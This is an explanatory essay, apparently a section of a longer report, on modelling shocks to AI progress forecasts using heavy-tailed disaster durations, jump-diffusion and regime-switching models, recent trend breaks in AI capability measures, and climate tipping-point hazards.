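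The rare-disaster models assume that a country has the same chance every year of staying in a disaster, which gives disaster lengths a thin tail. But some real disruptions become harder to end the longer they last. Clauset and colleagues estimate that civil wars end at a rate of 0.57 a year at first but only 0.09 a year once they have lasted five years, so a war that reaches that point goes on for another 11 years on average. They also fit a Weibull distribution to the same data, and its tail is heavier than an exponential's but lighter than any power law's. *Power Law Distribution of the Duration and Magnitude of Recessions* found that a power law fits recessions longer than a year almost perfectly in 17 economies.

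Interstate wars are shorter. In Clauset and colleagues' data, 79% ended within two years, and the longest lasted 11 years. For a war over Taiwan, the time needed to rebuild chip factories could therefore matter more than the length of the fighting.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2007 how a heavy tail can dominate an economic calculation. In his model, shocks to consumption follow a bell curve, but people have to estimate its variance from limited data. Accounting for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a distribution with power-law tails. The standard model also assumes that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, so the expected value of a safe asset can be infinite. In 2009 Weitzman extended the argument to climate change. His result, known as the dismal theorem, is that if the tail of possible damage is heavy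 enough, a cost-benefit analysis would justify paying almost any price to avoid the risk.

In Barro and Jin's simpler version, a disaster raises the value of an extra unit of consumption to z^γ times its normal level, where γ is risk aversion. The average of z^γ is finite only if α is greater than γ. The same condition applies to the mean delay under hyperbolic growth, with φ in place of γ. Barro and Jin estimate γ at about 3, which is below their central estimate of α but inside its 95% interval.

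More data would not settle whether the average is infinite. Barro and Jin imagine a "super disaster" with a 0.01% chance of occurring each year and a much heavier tail. Such disasters could determine the answer, yet there would be a 61% chance of not seeing one in 5,000 years of independent observations.

The main objections concern the assumptions about the very end of the tail. Any limit on losses below 100% makes the result finite. Barro and Jin also point out that no asset can pay out after the end of the world, so a supposedly safe asset would not be infinitely valuable in that case. Investors do not demand an infinite premium for holding stocks. Critics of the climate version add that societies can learn and respond while the damage is still growing. These are good reasons to reject an infinite price, but the result may depend on where the modeller sets the limit on losses.

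The mean delay in an AI forecast has the same weakness. The next table shows the mean length of interruptions that last at least 6 months, with any interruption longer than the cap counted as equal to the cap. The second exponent comes from Cirillo and Taleb's study of war casualties and is used only as an example of a very heavy tail.

| Cap | Mean, α = 1.5 | Mean, α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 years | 3.1 years |
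| 50 years | 1.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 1,000 years | 1.5 years | 18 years |
| None | 1.5 years | Infinite |

In the last column, the mean mostly reflects the cap. The median is about 17 months in every row.

### What to report, and when not to fit a tail

Quantiles avoid this problem. A forecaster can report the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the chance of arrival by particular years, all of which stay finite however heavy the tail is. They are also the only option if some runs never reach the milestone, because the mean arrival date then doesn't exist. If a decision requires a mean, the forecaster should state the cap and show the result for at least one other cap. Cirillo and Taleb measure the share of total war casualties that comes from the single largest event, and the same check works for simulated delays. If one run in a large simulation accounts for a sizeable share of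 all the delay, the mean is not reliable.

Extreme quantiles can also be unreliable. The 99.9th percentile of a fitted tail can lie far beyond the largest observation, and it then depends on the exponent almost as much as the mean does.

The precision of the exponent depends mainly on the number of events above the threshold. For a power law with a known minimum, the standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of that number. Suppose the estimate is 1.5:

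- With 5 events, the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 3.1, so the mean may be infinite or both the mean and the variance may be finite.
- With 22 events, as in Barro and Jin's upper tail, it runs from 0.9 to 2.2, which still leaves both questions open.
- With 50 events, it runs from 1.1 to 1.9. The mean is then probably finite and the variance infinite.

These intervals assume that events are independent and follow a true power law, so the real uncertainty is larger. With fewer than about 20 events, a fitted exponent is little more than a guess, so a modeller should choose a range of exponents from comparable records and show how the forecast changes across that range.

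AI's record has no long interruptions to which a modeller could fit a distribution of lengths. For a war that cuts off chip supplies, a modeller can start from the durations of past interstate wars and the time needed to build a chip factory. No comparable dataset exists for a ban on large training runs, and its length depends on whether governments keep renewing it. For a ban, a modeller can assign probabilities to a few lengths, such as six months, two years and ten years, and include some chance that it never ends.

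## Simulating sudden drops with jump-diffusion processes

After choosing how often shocks come and how large they are, a modeller has to add them to a growing series to estimate when it reaches the milestone. Finance has a standard tool for this, the jump-diffusion process, which combines a trend, ordinary noise and occasional jumps. Analysts designed it to describe the level of a share price, but a forecaster needs the date when the series reaches the milestone, and a jump that sharply lowers the level may delay that date only slightly.

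### Merton's equation

In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. They assumed that share prices move continuously and so can change only slightly in a very short time. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, argued that important news can move a price a long way at once, and added jumps:

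dS/S = (a − hk)dt + σdZ + dq

- S is the level, which is a share price for Merton and effective compute in an AI forecast.
- a is the average growth rate, with the effect of jumps included.
- h is the hazard rate, the average number of jumps a year.
- k is the average proportional change in S when a jump happens. If every jump destroys 30%, k is −0.3.
- σ is the size of the ordinary noise, and dZ is a small random step from a bell curve.
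- dq is zero except when a jump happens. It then equals Y − 1, where Y is the random factor by which the jump multiplies S.

(Merton writes α for a and λ for h.) Jumps follow a Poisson process, and their sizes are independent of one another.

The term −hk keeps average growth at a by cancelling the average effect of the jumps, which change S by a proportion hk a year. If the jumps are losses, k is negative, so S grows slightly faster than a in quiet periods.

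Adding more noise to a forecast is not a substitute for adding jumps. Merton considers a trader who sells options and hedges them by the Black–Scholes method. The trader usually earns a little more than expected, but occasionally a jump causes a large loss. Merton points out that no finite value of σ in the formula would have protected the trader. Similarly, raising σ in an AI forecast makes every year more variable in both directions, but will hardly ever produce nine normal years and one collapse.

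### Why the lopsidedness fades

The formulas are simpler in logarithms. Let X be the growth in ln S since the start, g the logarithmic growth rate between jumps and j = ln Y the size of a jump. Writing E for an average, after t years:

mean of X = (g + hE[j])t

variance of X = (σ² + hE[j²])t

skewness of X = hE[j³] / [(σ² + hE[j²])^(3/2) × √t]

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and a negative value means a longer tail on the low side. Suppose 30% losses occur at a rate of 5% a year and σ is 0.1. The skewness is −1.08 after 1 year, −0.54 after 4 years and −0.11 after 100 years.

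The skew fades over time because of the √t in the last formula. After one year, about 95% of paths have had no jump and nearly all the rest have had one, so the split is very lopsided. After a century, the average path has had five jumps and most have had between two and eight, so good and bad luck are more evenly spread. AI forecasts cover periods much shorter than the average 20 years between shocks, so a wider bell curve is a poor substitute for the jumps.

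### Jumps in both directions

Merton's equation allows any distribution of jump sizes. In the usual version, j follows a bell curve, so the same distribution produces both gains and losses. If the curve is centred on a 30% loss with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 96% of jumps are losses, and about 1 in 100,000 raises effective compute by 65% or more.

Kou's *A Jump-Diffusion Model for Option Pricing* (2002) draws jump sizes from a double-exponential distribution. A jump goes up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p. The chance that an upward jump exceeds x is e^(−x/u), where u is the average upward jump in logarithms, and downward jumps follow the same rule with their own average, d. Kou wanted to reproduce the heavy tails of real share returns while keeping the equations solvable. The distribution is useful for AI forecasts because a modeller can set the frequency and size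 of algorithmic breakthroughs without changing those of disasters.

The exponential shape also makes small jumps the most common. For losses, it is equivalent to a power law in 1/(1 − b) with a tail exponent of 1/d. Barro and Jin fitted a power law of this form to economic disasters.

### The first crossing of a threshold

A path reaches the milestone when X first covers some distance L, a moment called the first-passage time. The median run of the illustrative forecast needs a 256-fold increase, so L is ln 256, or 5.545.

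If all jumps are downward, the average first-passage time is:

L/(g + hE[j])

The denominator is the net drift, the average growth rate of X including jumps. The formula works because X rises only continuously, so it is exactly at L when it crosses. Average progress by the crossing is therefore L, and it also equals the net drift multiplied by the average crossing time.

With g at 1.386 and 30% losses occurring at a rate of 5% a year, the net drift is 1.386 − 0.05 × 0.357 = 1.368. The average arrival time rises from 4.00 years to 5.545/1.368 ≈ 4.05 years, a delay of 19 days. Without noise, the roughly 82% of paths that have no jump still arrive after exactly 4 years. The delay is proportional to the distance, so it is about 8 days for a run that would otherwise take 1.6 years and 48 days for one that would take 10.

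Noise does not appear in the formula. It spreads the dates around the average, but with σ at 0.1 this spread has a standard deviation of less than two months. That is small for a forecast whose 10th and 90th percentiles are more than eight years apart, so a modeller can often leave the noise out.

Upward jumps complicate the calculation because a path can land beyond the threshold. Kou and Wang (2002), in *First Passage Times of a Jump Diffusion Process*, call the excess the overshoot. For most distributions of jump sizes, nobody has an exact formula for it. Exponential jumps are an exception because they have no memory: if an upward jump carries the path over the line, the excess has the same distribution wherever the jump began. The average first-passage time is then:

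(L + average overshoot)/(net drift)

Suppose disasters and breakthroughs each come at 5% a year. Measured in logarithms, the average disaster is still a 30% loss, and the average breakthrough doubles effective compute. The net drift is 1.403, the average overshoot is 0.017, and the average arrival is 3.96 years, about two weeks earlier than with no jumps. A doubling equals six months of growth, but a breakthrough three months before the milestone can bring it forward by only three months. The overshoot term accounts for this limit.

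About 2.4% of these paths reach the milestone by jumping over it. Some would pass the next milestone at the same instant, which is hard to believe if a company must first train a new model to use the breakthrough. A modeller might therefore spread large upward jumps over several months.

Kou and Wang also show that the average first-passage time is finite only if the net drift is positive. If it is negative, some paths never reach the threshold. With growth this fast, 30% losses would have to occur nearly four times a year to bring the net drift to zero.

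### Making a jump start an interruption

The delay is only 19 days because Merton's process returns to normal growth immediately after each loss. This is reasonable for a share price, since investors have already priced in the bad news, but a bombed chip factory produces nothing until someone rebuilds it.

One remedy is to let each jump also start an interruption of fixed or random length. Another is to make the growth rate jump down and recover gradually. If growth falls to zero and the shortfall then shrinks at a rate κ, the lost growth eventually adds up to a delay of 1/κ years. If the shortfall halves each year, κ is 0.693 and the delay is 1.44 years, on top of the 3 months for the lost stock.

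The table shows the median run with these changes and a shock rate of 5% a year while growth is normal. For simplicity, it assumes that no second shock strikes during a complete halt.

| Effect of each shock | Delay per shock | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 30% loss, normal growth resumes at once | 3 months | 4.05 years |
| 30% loss and a 6-month halt | 9 months | 4.15 years |
| 30% loss and growth that recovers by half each year | Up to 20 months | About 4.3 years |
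| 30% loss and a 2-year halt | 27 months | 4.46 years |

A two-year halt makes the average delay nearly nine times as long, although the shocks are no more frequent and destroy no more compute. Individual delays also vary widely around these averages. With two-year halts, 82% of paths lose no time and nearly all the others lose more than two years.

### The simulation, step by step

Kou and Wang's formula assumes constant drift, so a process with interruptions usually needs simulation. For the illustrative forecast, the procedure is:

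1. Draw a waiting time T from the smooth forecast's lognormal distribution and set L to 1.386 × T, the growth that this run needs.
2. Start with X and t at zero and growth at its normal rate.
3. Move forward one week. Add a week's growth to X, or less if an interruption is under way. If the model includes noise, add σ × √(1/52) × a random draw from a standard bell curve.
4. Decide at random whether a shock strikes during the week, with probability 1 − e^(−h/52). If it does, draw its size, add j to X, and draw the length of any interruption it starts.
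5. If X has reached L, record the date and end the run. If 100 years have passed, record that the milestone did not arrive. Otherwise go back to step 3.
6. Repeat at least 10,000 times and read off the percentiles. The far tail needs many more runs.
7. Repeat with the same values of T and the same noise but no shocks. The difference between the two sets of dates is the effect of the shocks.

The weekly step introduces a small error, because a path can cross the threshold and fall back between two checks. Kou and Wang measured this error with parameters typical of finance. The true chance of crossing within a year was 25.6%, but a simulation with 200 steps gave 24.4% and one with 2,000 steps gave 25.1%. The error is less serious for AI because the trend is much stronger than the noise. Even monthly steps would make dates only about half a month late, and interpolating between the last two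 steps removes most of that delay.

Without noise, the modeller does not need weekly steps. They can draw the time until the next shock from an exponential distribution and check whether the path reaches L first. If it does not, they apply the shock and draw again. This is faster and has no error from the step size.

### Roodman's model of world output

A diffusion without jumps already exists for faster-than-exponential growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019:

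dQ = (sQ^(1+B) + δQ)dt + σ√(Q × Q^(1+B)) dZ

Q is world output, s is the strength of the feedback from output to further growth, and δ is depreciation. B is the scale effect, which makes growth faster as the economy gets larger. It plays the same role as φ in the hyperbolic formulas for delays. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

The odd-looking noise term makes the equation solvable. Replacing Q with Q^(−B) turns it into a square-root process, the kind Wachter used to model changing disaster risk. Infinite output corresponds to zero in the new variable, so the date of the explosion is a first-passage time, the moment the variable first reaches zero. The median explosion date is 2047, and using different stretches of the data moves it to 2041 or 2060. Roodman does not expect infinite output and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than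 standard growth theory suggests. There is good reason to be cautious about such extrapolations. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve without noise and projected that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) simulates 10,000 histories and draws new parameters for each, as step 1 above draws a new T. Chance alone greatly affects when growth explodes. Among 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, growth explodes by 3000 BCE in one and still has not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

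Jumps would let this model treat a plague differently from a recession. In the abstract of a draft, Roodman asks how negative shocks are distributed, from mild recessions to pandemics, but a continuous process has to cover that whole range with one noise term. The exact form of that term was a mathematical convenience, and Roodman warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been. With jumps, rare disasters would have their own frequency and size. They could matter a good deal, because world output grows far more slowly than effective compute. By the hyperbolic formula, a sudden 30% loss of output with 28 years left, as there were in 2019, would delay the explosion by about 6 years. However, jumps would probably rule out the exact solution, so fitting the model would require simulation.

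However, jumps in output would not fix the model's biggest misfit. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. An upward jump could explain that, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those predictions started from the latest known level and so already included any earlier jump. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. Growth stayed fast for a century and later stayed slow for decades, which points to lasting changes in the growth rate.

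### Noise that looks like jumps

Jumps are much harder to estimate from AI's historical record than to simulate. If a modeller has 15 annual figures for effective compute and the true hazard rate is 5% a year, there is a 47% chance that the record contains no jumps.

Even if the record contains a jump, noise can hide it. With σ at 0.3, growth falls between threefold and 5.4-fold in about two-thirds of ordinary years. A year with a 30% loss would typically show 2.8-fold growth, but noise alone makes growth at least that slow in about 12% of years, or nearly two years in 15. The modeller could explain the same figures with either large noise and no jumps or small noise and one jump.

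Weekly counts of working chips would reveal jumps that annual totals hide. Weekly noise is only 0.3 × √(1/52) = 0.04, so a sudden 30% loss would be more than eight times the normal variation. Jumps would still be just as rare with weekly data, though.

Jump-diffusions are hard to fit even in finance, where researchers have far more data. *A Simulation and Empirical Study of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Bégin and Boudreault, 2025) examines the standard way of fitting jump-diffusions in which the noise level also varies over time. For nine share indices and more than 6,000 individual shares, the fitted models failed to reproduce key higher moments (the family of measures that includes skewness), which jumps are supposed to explain. For AI, it is safer to estimate noise from the short record and take the frequency and size of jumps from outside evidence such as wars and depressions.

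### Lowering the trend twice

Adding jumps to a forecast can also double-count past disruptions if the fitted trend already includes them. Suppose growth averaged 1.386 a year over a period when 30% losses occurred at a rate of 5% a year. Growth between the losses was then 1.386 + 0.018 = 1.404. Adding the same losses to a trend of 1.386 causes an error of only 19 days if they are instant, but more than 5 months if each one comes with a two-year halt.

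Merton's −hk term guards against this, although in this example it adds 0.015 rather than 0.018, because it preserves the average level and arrival dates depend on the average logarithm. Adding back the full 0.018 returns the average arrival to 4.00 years, and the jumps then change only the spread of dates around it.

The same correction is wrong if the record contains no shocks. A growth rate fitted to 15 years without shocks is already the rate between jumps. A modeller who copies Merton's equation unchanged would raise that rate to offset shocks that are not in the data, which would cancel most of the average delay that the jumps were meant to add. The correction should match the shocks in the fitted data rather than the shocks expected in future. It is zero for the illustrative forecast, because that forecast's growth rate already excludes shocks.

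## Modelling spells of fast, stalled and disrupted progress

In the jump-diffusion examples, most of the delay came from the halts that followed the jumps, and each halt needed an extra rule. A regime-switching model can represent these halts without one. At any moment, progress is in one of a few states, or regimes, each with its own growth rate, and it moves between them at random. Stalls and bursts of unusually fast progress can therefore both be modelled as periods that begin, last for some time and end.

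### Hamilton's model

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, introduced the best-known model of this kind to describe how the US economy moves in and out of recession. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives a simpler version:

growth this quarter = m(s) + noise

Here s is the state, 1 for an expansion and 2 for a recession, and m(s) is average growth in that state. Economists see only the growth figures, so the state is hidden. The chance of each state next quarter depends only on the state this quarter. For US data from 1947 to 2004, the best-fitting values are annual growth of 4.6% in expansions and −0.5% in recessions, with a noise standard deviation of 3.3 points. The chance of continuing into the next quarter is 92% for an expansion and 74% for a recession.

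To infer the hidden state, an economist applies a filter, which repeats three steps each quarter:

1. Predict the state. If there was a 10% chance of recession last quarter, the chance this quarter is 0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 14.6%.
2. Compare the new figure with each state. Suppose output shrinks at an annual rate of 2%. A figure that low is 6.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion.
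3. Update the prediction by Bayes' rule. The chance of recession rises from 14.6% to 52%.

A second quarter at −2% would raise it to 83%. The filter also gives the probability of the whole series of growth figures, so a computer can search for the growth rates and transition probabilities that make the data most likely.

After a recession in this model, growth returns to its normal expansion rate without making up the lost output. Hamilton's 1989 estimates imply that a typical recession permanently lowers output by 3%. A modeller who expects AI companies to catch up after a pause would need to add a state with faster growth.

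### How long a spell lasts

A fixed chance of leaving a state each period also fixes the distribution of spell lengths. If p is the chance of staying, a spell lasts exactly d periods with probability:

p^(d−1) × (1 − p)

Chiappa (2014) points out in *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* that spell lengths follow a geometric distribution when a spell has the same chance of ending in every period. As the periods get very short, the distribution becomes exponential. A spell with a constant exit rate x per year then lasts longer than t years with probability e^(−xt), and its average length is 1/x years. Short spells are always the most likely, however long the average. That may be reasonable for a funding slump, but not for the loss of a chip factory that takes years to rebuild.

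A semi-Markov model removes this restriction. When progress enters a state, the modeller draws the length of the spell from any chosen distribution, and draws the next state when the spell ends. Chiappa also describes a way to keep constant exit rates but make very short spells rare, which is to split one state into several identical copies that progress must pass through in turn. The table compares three distributions of spell lengths, all with an average of two years:

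| Distribution of lengths | Under 6 months | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exit rate of 0.5 a year | 22% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Four copies in a row, each with an exit rate of 2 a year | 2% | 1% | 0.0003% |
| Power law with exponent 1.5 and a minimum of 8 months | 0% | 5% | 1.7% |

The long-run share of time spent in each state depends only on the average spell lengths, so all three rows imply the same average speed, but they differ in the late tail of the forecast.

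Which shape the evidence supports depends on the kind of disruption. *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (1997) finds that economic contractions become more likely to end as they go on, which favours something like the second row. Civil wars, by contrast, become harder to end the longer they last.

A model with more flexible spell lengths needs more data because it has more parameters to estimate. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) puts the number of parameters in a three-state model at 8 if spell lengths follow a simple one-parameter distribution, and at 74 if every length up to 24 months has its own probability. A semi-Markov forecast that begins partway through a spell also needs a distribution for the time remaining, which depends on how long the spell has already lasted unless the exit rate is constant.

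### A three-state example

Suppose AI progress has three states, with made-up rates:

- **Fast:** progress runs at full speed, which in the illustrative forecast means fourfold growth in effective compute each year. This state turns into a stall at a rate of 0.10 a year and into a disruption at 0.03 a year.
- **Stalled:** progress runs at 0.4 of full speed. Stalls end at a rate of 0.5 a year, and fast progress resumes.
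- **Disrupted:** progress stops. Disruptions also end at a rate of 0.5 a year and give way to fast progress.

In the long run, stalls must begin as often as they end. If F, S and D are the shares of time in the three states, then 0.10F = 0.5S and 0.03F = 0.5D. So S is 0.2F and D is 0.06F, and because the shares add up to 1:

F = 1/1.26 ≈ 79%, S ≈ 16%, D ≈ 5%

The average speed is 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.16 ≈ 0.85, so a path that needs 4 years of full-speed progress takes about 4/0.85 ≈ 4.7 years.

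That figure is a long-run approximation. The exact average depends on the state in which the forecast starts:

| Years needed at full speed | Starts fast | Starts stalled | Starts disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 4 | 4.6 years | 5.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 11.6 years | 12.7 years | 13.6 years |

The starting state matters most for early arrivals. Starting in a disruption rather than in the fast state more than doubles the time for the shortest run but adds only about a sixth to the longest. The effect fades because the chance of being in the fast state approaches 79% from any starting state, with the gap halving every 13 months.

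Delays also vary widely around these averages. Of the 4-year paths that start fast, 59% never leave that state and arrive on time. The others arrive 17 months late on average. Applying the three states to the whole illustrative forecast, again starting fast, moves the 10th percentile from 1.6 years to about 1.7, the median from 4 to about 4.5, and the 90th percentile from 10 to about 11.9.

A forecaster may not know the current state. Suppose the forecaster was sure that progress was fast, but it has just stalled, and growth in effective compute has an annual noise of 0.3 (in logarithms). If we leave out the disrupted state for simplicity, one typical stalled quarter raises the filter's probability of a stall to only 6%. The probability rises to 18% after two such quarters, 36% after three and 57% after four. After four quarters, the forecaster should therefore start 57% of the simulated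 runs in the stalled state.

The same method can include bursts of fast progress. Adding a burst state with twice the normal speed, which starts at a rate of 0.05 per year and ends at a rate of 0.5 per year, raises the average speed to 0.94. The 4-year path then takes about 4.25 years instead of 4.7.

### Has AI progress changed regime?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 AI models on a single capability scale. They then fitted two connected trends to the best models over time and estimated the date of the break from the data. The break came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just under the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

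Even a result above the threshold would have been weak evidence, because Ho and colleagues' method found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. The likely cause of the faster trend is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, only in September 2024. METR's time horizons also began to double faster in 2024, which is some evidence that the change is real.

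There may have been a second break in late 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well 20 AI models design experiments and learn from the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. They measured performance in two ways, with different results:

- The compute multiplier compares how much computing power the best human expert and the AI need to reach the same score. It doubled every 14 months until 11 December 2025 and every 3 months after that. A test that allowed for the search over possible dates found the break highly significant (p < 0.001).
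- The performance multiplier compares the quality of their final results, however much of the compute budget they used. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and the test found no significant break (p = 0.12).

AI models have become much more efficient at reaching a given result, but it isn't clear that the quality of their final results is improving any faster than before. Whether this counts as a new regime depends on whether efficiency or final quality matters more for AI research. The eight tasks also have quick, clear scoring, which real research often lacks.

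Assuming that a new rate of progress is permanent can change a forecast a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. A regime-switching model would give the fast trend some chance each year of ending, so only part of that shift would remain.

### The S-curve alternative

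Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, offer another explanation for changes in speed. New technologies often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near their limits. In their model, capability is the product of one S-curve for basic language models and another for reasoning (on a logarithmic scale, the curves add). They prove that a series of S-curves can look exponential for a long time and then flatten once the last one passes its midpoint.

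Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models. The midpoint was November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their projection stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. They also fitted a single S-curve, whose midpoint, June 2025, had already passed. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and said that another breakthrough could prevent it.

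Later measurements are evidence against the plateau. Nguyen and Fithian found that time horizons were still growing exponentially up to METR's measurement of Claude Mythos in May 2026. This counts against the single S-curve, but the data ended too early to test the two-curve version. In November, however, time horizons were still doubling at the same pace as early in the year. If progress does consist of S-curves, a new one must have started in time to keep growth from slowing.

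The flat stretch in METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes probably doesn't explain the trend, though it could in principle create a false break. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's time horizons.

A forecaster who expects more S-curves after the current one can still use a regime-switching model. The gap between breakthroughs is a stalled state, and its exit rate is the chance per year of finding the next breakthrough. But the forecaster cannot estimate that chance from the shape of the current curve.

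### Setting the slow states

Progress sped up at both breaks, in April 2024 and December 2025, so neither is an example of fast progress giving way to a stall. But they suggest how slow a stall might be. If progress fell back to its earlier rate, it would run at 0.51 times its present speed on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, or 0.21 times on TasteVal's compute multiplier. The example's speed of 0.4 is between the two.

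A modeller must use older history or judgement to estimate how often stalls happen. The obvious precedents are the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s, when disappointed funders withdrew support. They affected a small field that relied heavily on public grants, so they are only a loose guide to a large commercial industry. For disruptions, the modeller can use the record of national economic disasters. The estimates by Nakamura and colleagues imply an exit rate of 0.18 a year, which would lengthen the 4-year path from 4.7 years to 5.1.

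AI's own record is too short to estimate these rates well. If the rates in the example were correct, a 15-year record that began in the fast state would contain about 1.2 stalls and 0.4 disruptions on average. If a modeller observed one stall in 12 years of fast progress and used a Jeffreys prior, the 90% interval for the rate at which stalls begin would run from 1.5% to 33% a year. Across that interval, the long-run estimate for the 4-year path would range from 4.3 to 5.4 years.

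Economists have more data but face the same problem. Hamilton notes that the postwar United States had only 11 recessions, which provide about 50 quarterly observations. He thinks this is enough to estimate one or two parameters of the recession state fairly well, and warns against models in which every parameter changes between states. The number of states is also hard to test. If there is only one, the transition probabilities have no true values to estimate, so the usual statistical test for comparing models doesn't work.

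The fitted states may also differ from those the modeller intended. *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach* (Boldin, 1996) refitted Hamilton's original model to revised data for 1952–84. It obtained results similar to Hamilton's only when the computer search began from particular values. Two other solutions fitted better, and in the best of them the low state lasted a single quarter, so it picked out isolated bad quarters rather than recessions. With two more years of data, Hamilton's solution disappeared. The simpler model in Hamilton's survey later recovered recognisable recessions from GDP alone, but it had 57 years of data.

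Modellers have to name the states they fit, and they can easily label a run of slow quarters a "stall" and then find a cause for it. For AI, it is safer to define each slow state by its cause before looking at the data. A ban on large training runs and a disappointing generation of models might both cut progress to 0.4 of full speed. They need different exit rates, because the ban ends when governments lift it and the technical stall ends when researchers find a better method.

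## Borrowing tipping-point hazards from climate economics

In the three-state example, a disruption was equally likely to begin in any year of fast progress, and every disruption eventually ended. Some threats to AI progress don't follow that pattern. Governments may become more likely to ban large training runs as AI grows more powerful, and such a ban could be permanent. Climate economists study similar events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, which warming makes more likely and later cooling would not reverse.

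### Smooth damages in the early models

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Production emits carbon, carbon raises the temperature, and warming then lowers production. In most of these models, as Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) point out in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, the damage depends only on the current temperature. In DICE, a widely used model by the economist William Nordhaus, the share of output left after W degrees of warming is:

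1/(1 + aW + bW²)

Here a and b are constants. Damage rises smoothly with temperature and would disappear if the temperature fell back. A takeoff model makes a similar simplification when it derives capability from compute and research effort alone.

Random shocks are hard to add to many climate-economy models because these models calculate the best policy as well as projecting its effects. With shocks, the model has to find the best policy for every state that the economy and the climate might reach. Cai and colleagues used a few million processor-core hours on a supercomputer to do this. A takeoff forecast doesn't involve choosing a policy, so adding shocks to it takes far less computation.

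Climate economists usually measure a tipping point's importance by its effect on the social cost of carbon. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the 2023 version of DICE, defines this cost as the discounted value of the consumption lost when one more ton of carbon dioxide is emitted, and gives a baseline estimate of $66.

### An unknown threshold

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, modelled a policymaker who knows that warming could permanently change how the climate behaves, but not at what temperature. Each period without tipping shows that the threshold lies above the highest temperature so far. In the simplest case, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between that temperature, M, and an upper limit, U. Warming to a new high of W then triggers the change with probability:

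(W − M)/(U − M)

If M is 1°C and U is 5°C, the next half-degree carries a 12.5% risk. If the world reaches 3°C without crossing the threshold, the next half-degree carries a 25% risk, because the threshold must lie somewhere in the remaining two degrees. Staying at 3°C carries no risk, however long it lasts.

In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, which in models of this kind normally equals the social cost of carbon. The increase grows over time and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

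Cai and colleagues criticise this model and others like it for assuming that the full impact arrives at once and that its size is known. Climate scientists expect the Greenland ice sheet to keep melting for more than three hundred years once the process begins. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) argues that the phrase "tipping point" is misleading, because a change may become unavoidable abruptly and then take centuries to happen. Cai and colleagues also object to using any sharp threshold, because one unusually hot year could then trigger tipping even if the temperature fell again immediately.

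### A hazard that rises with temperature

Their own model, which Cai and Lontzek published in a later version in 2019, replaces the threshold with a hazard rate. The chance that a year passes without tipping is:

e^(−c × max(0, W − W₀))

W₀ is the temperature below which tipping cannot happen, and c (λ in Cai and colleagues' notation) sets how quickly the hazard rises above it. With c at 0.0035, the chance of tipping is about 0.7% a year at 2°C above W₀. The risk continues every year at that temperature, even if warming has stopped.

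Once tipping begins, damage grows through five stages over about 50 years to an average of 5% of world output, and it is permanent. The social cost of carbon rises from $38 to $189 per ton of carbon, or from about $10 to $52 per ton of carbon dioxide, but part of that rise comes from assuming that people are fairly willing to shift consumption between years. A smooth version with the same assumption gives $94 per ton of carbon, so tipping by itself roughly doubles the cost. This result does not depend on the kind of extreme catastrophe behind the dismal theorem.

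The social cost of carbon depends a lot on how quickly the damage unfolds. In one set of runs with an average final loss of 10%, it was $364 if the damage took 5 years and $195 if it took 200. Economic risk also affects the cost, and its effect doesn't simply add to that of tipping. When Cai and colleagues included uncertain economic growth as well as tipping, the cost fell from $189 to $125.

### Eight tipping points in one model

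Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found 52 papers that modelled the economics of tipping points, but only 21 had a basis in geophysics. They rebuilt the tipping mechanisms from this literature in a single model covering eight tipping points.

Some of the mechanisms, such as thawing permafrost, are gradual processes with no random trigger. Others have a yearly chance of tipping, 1 − e^(−h), where the hazard rate h rises with temperature. The Amazon rainforest module, for example, takes this approach from Cai and colleagues' framework. The module adds only 0.1% to the social cost of carbon because the only damage it includes from losing the forest is from the carbon released, which equals about five years of current fossil-fuel and industrial emissions.

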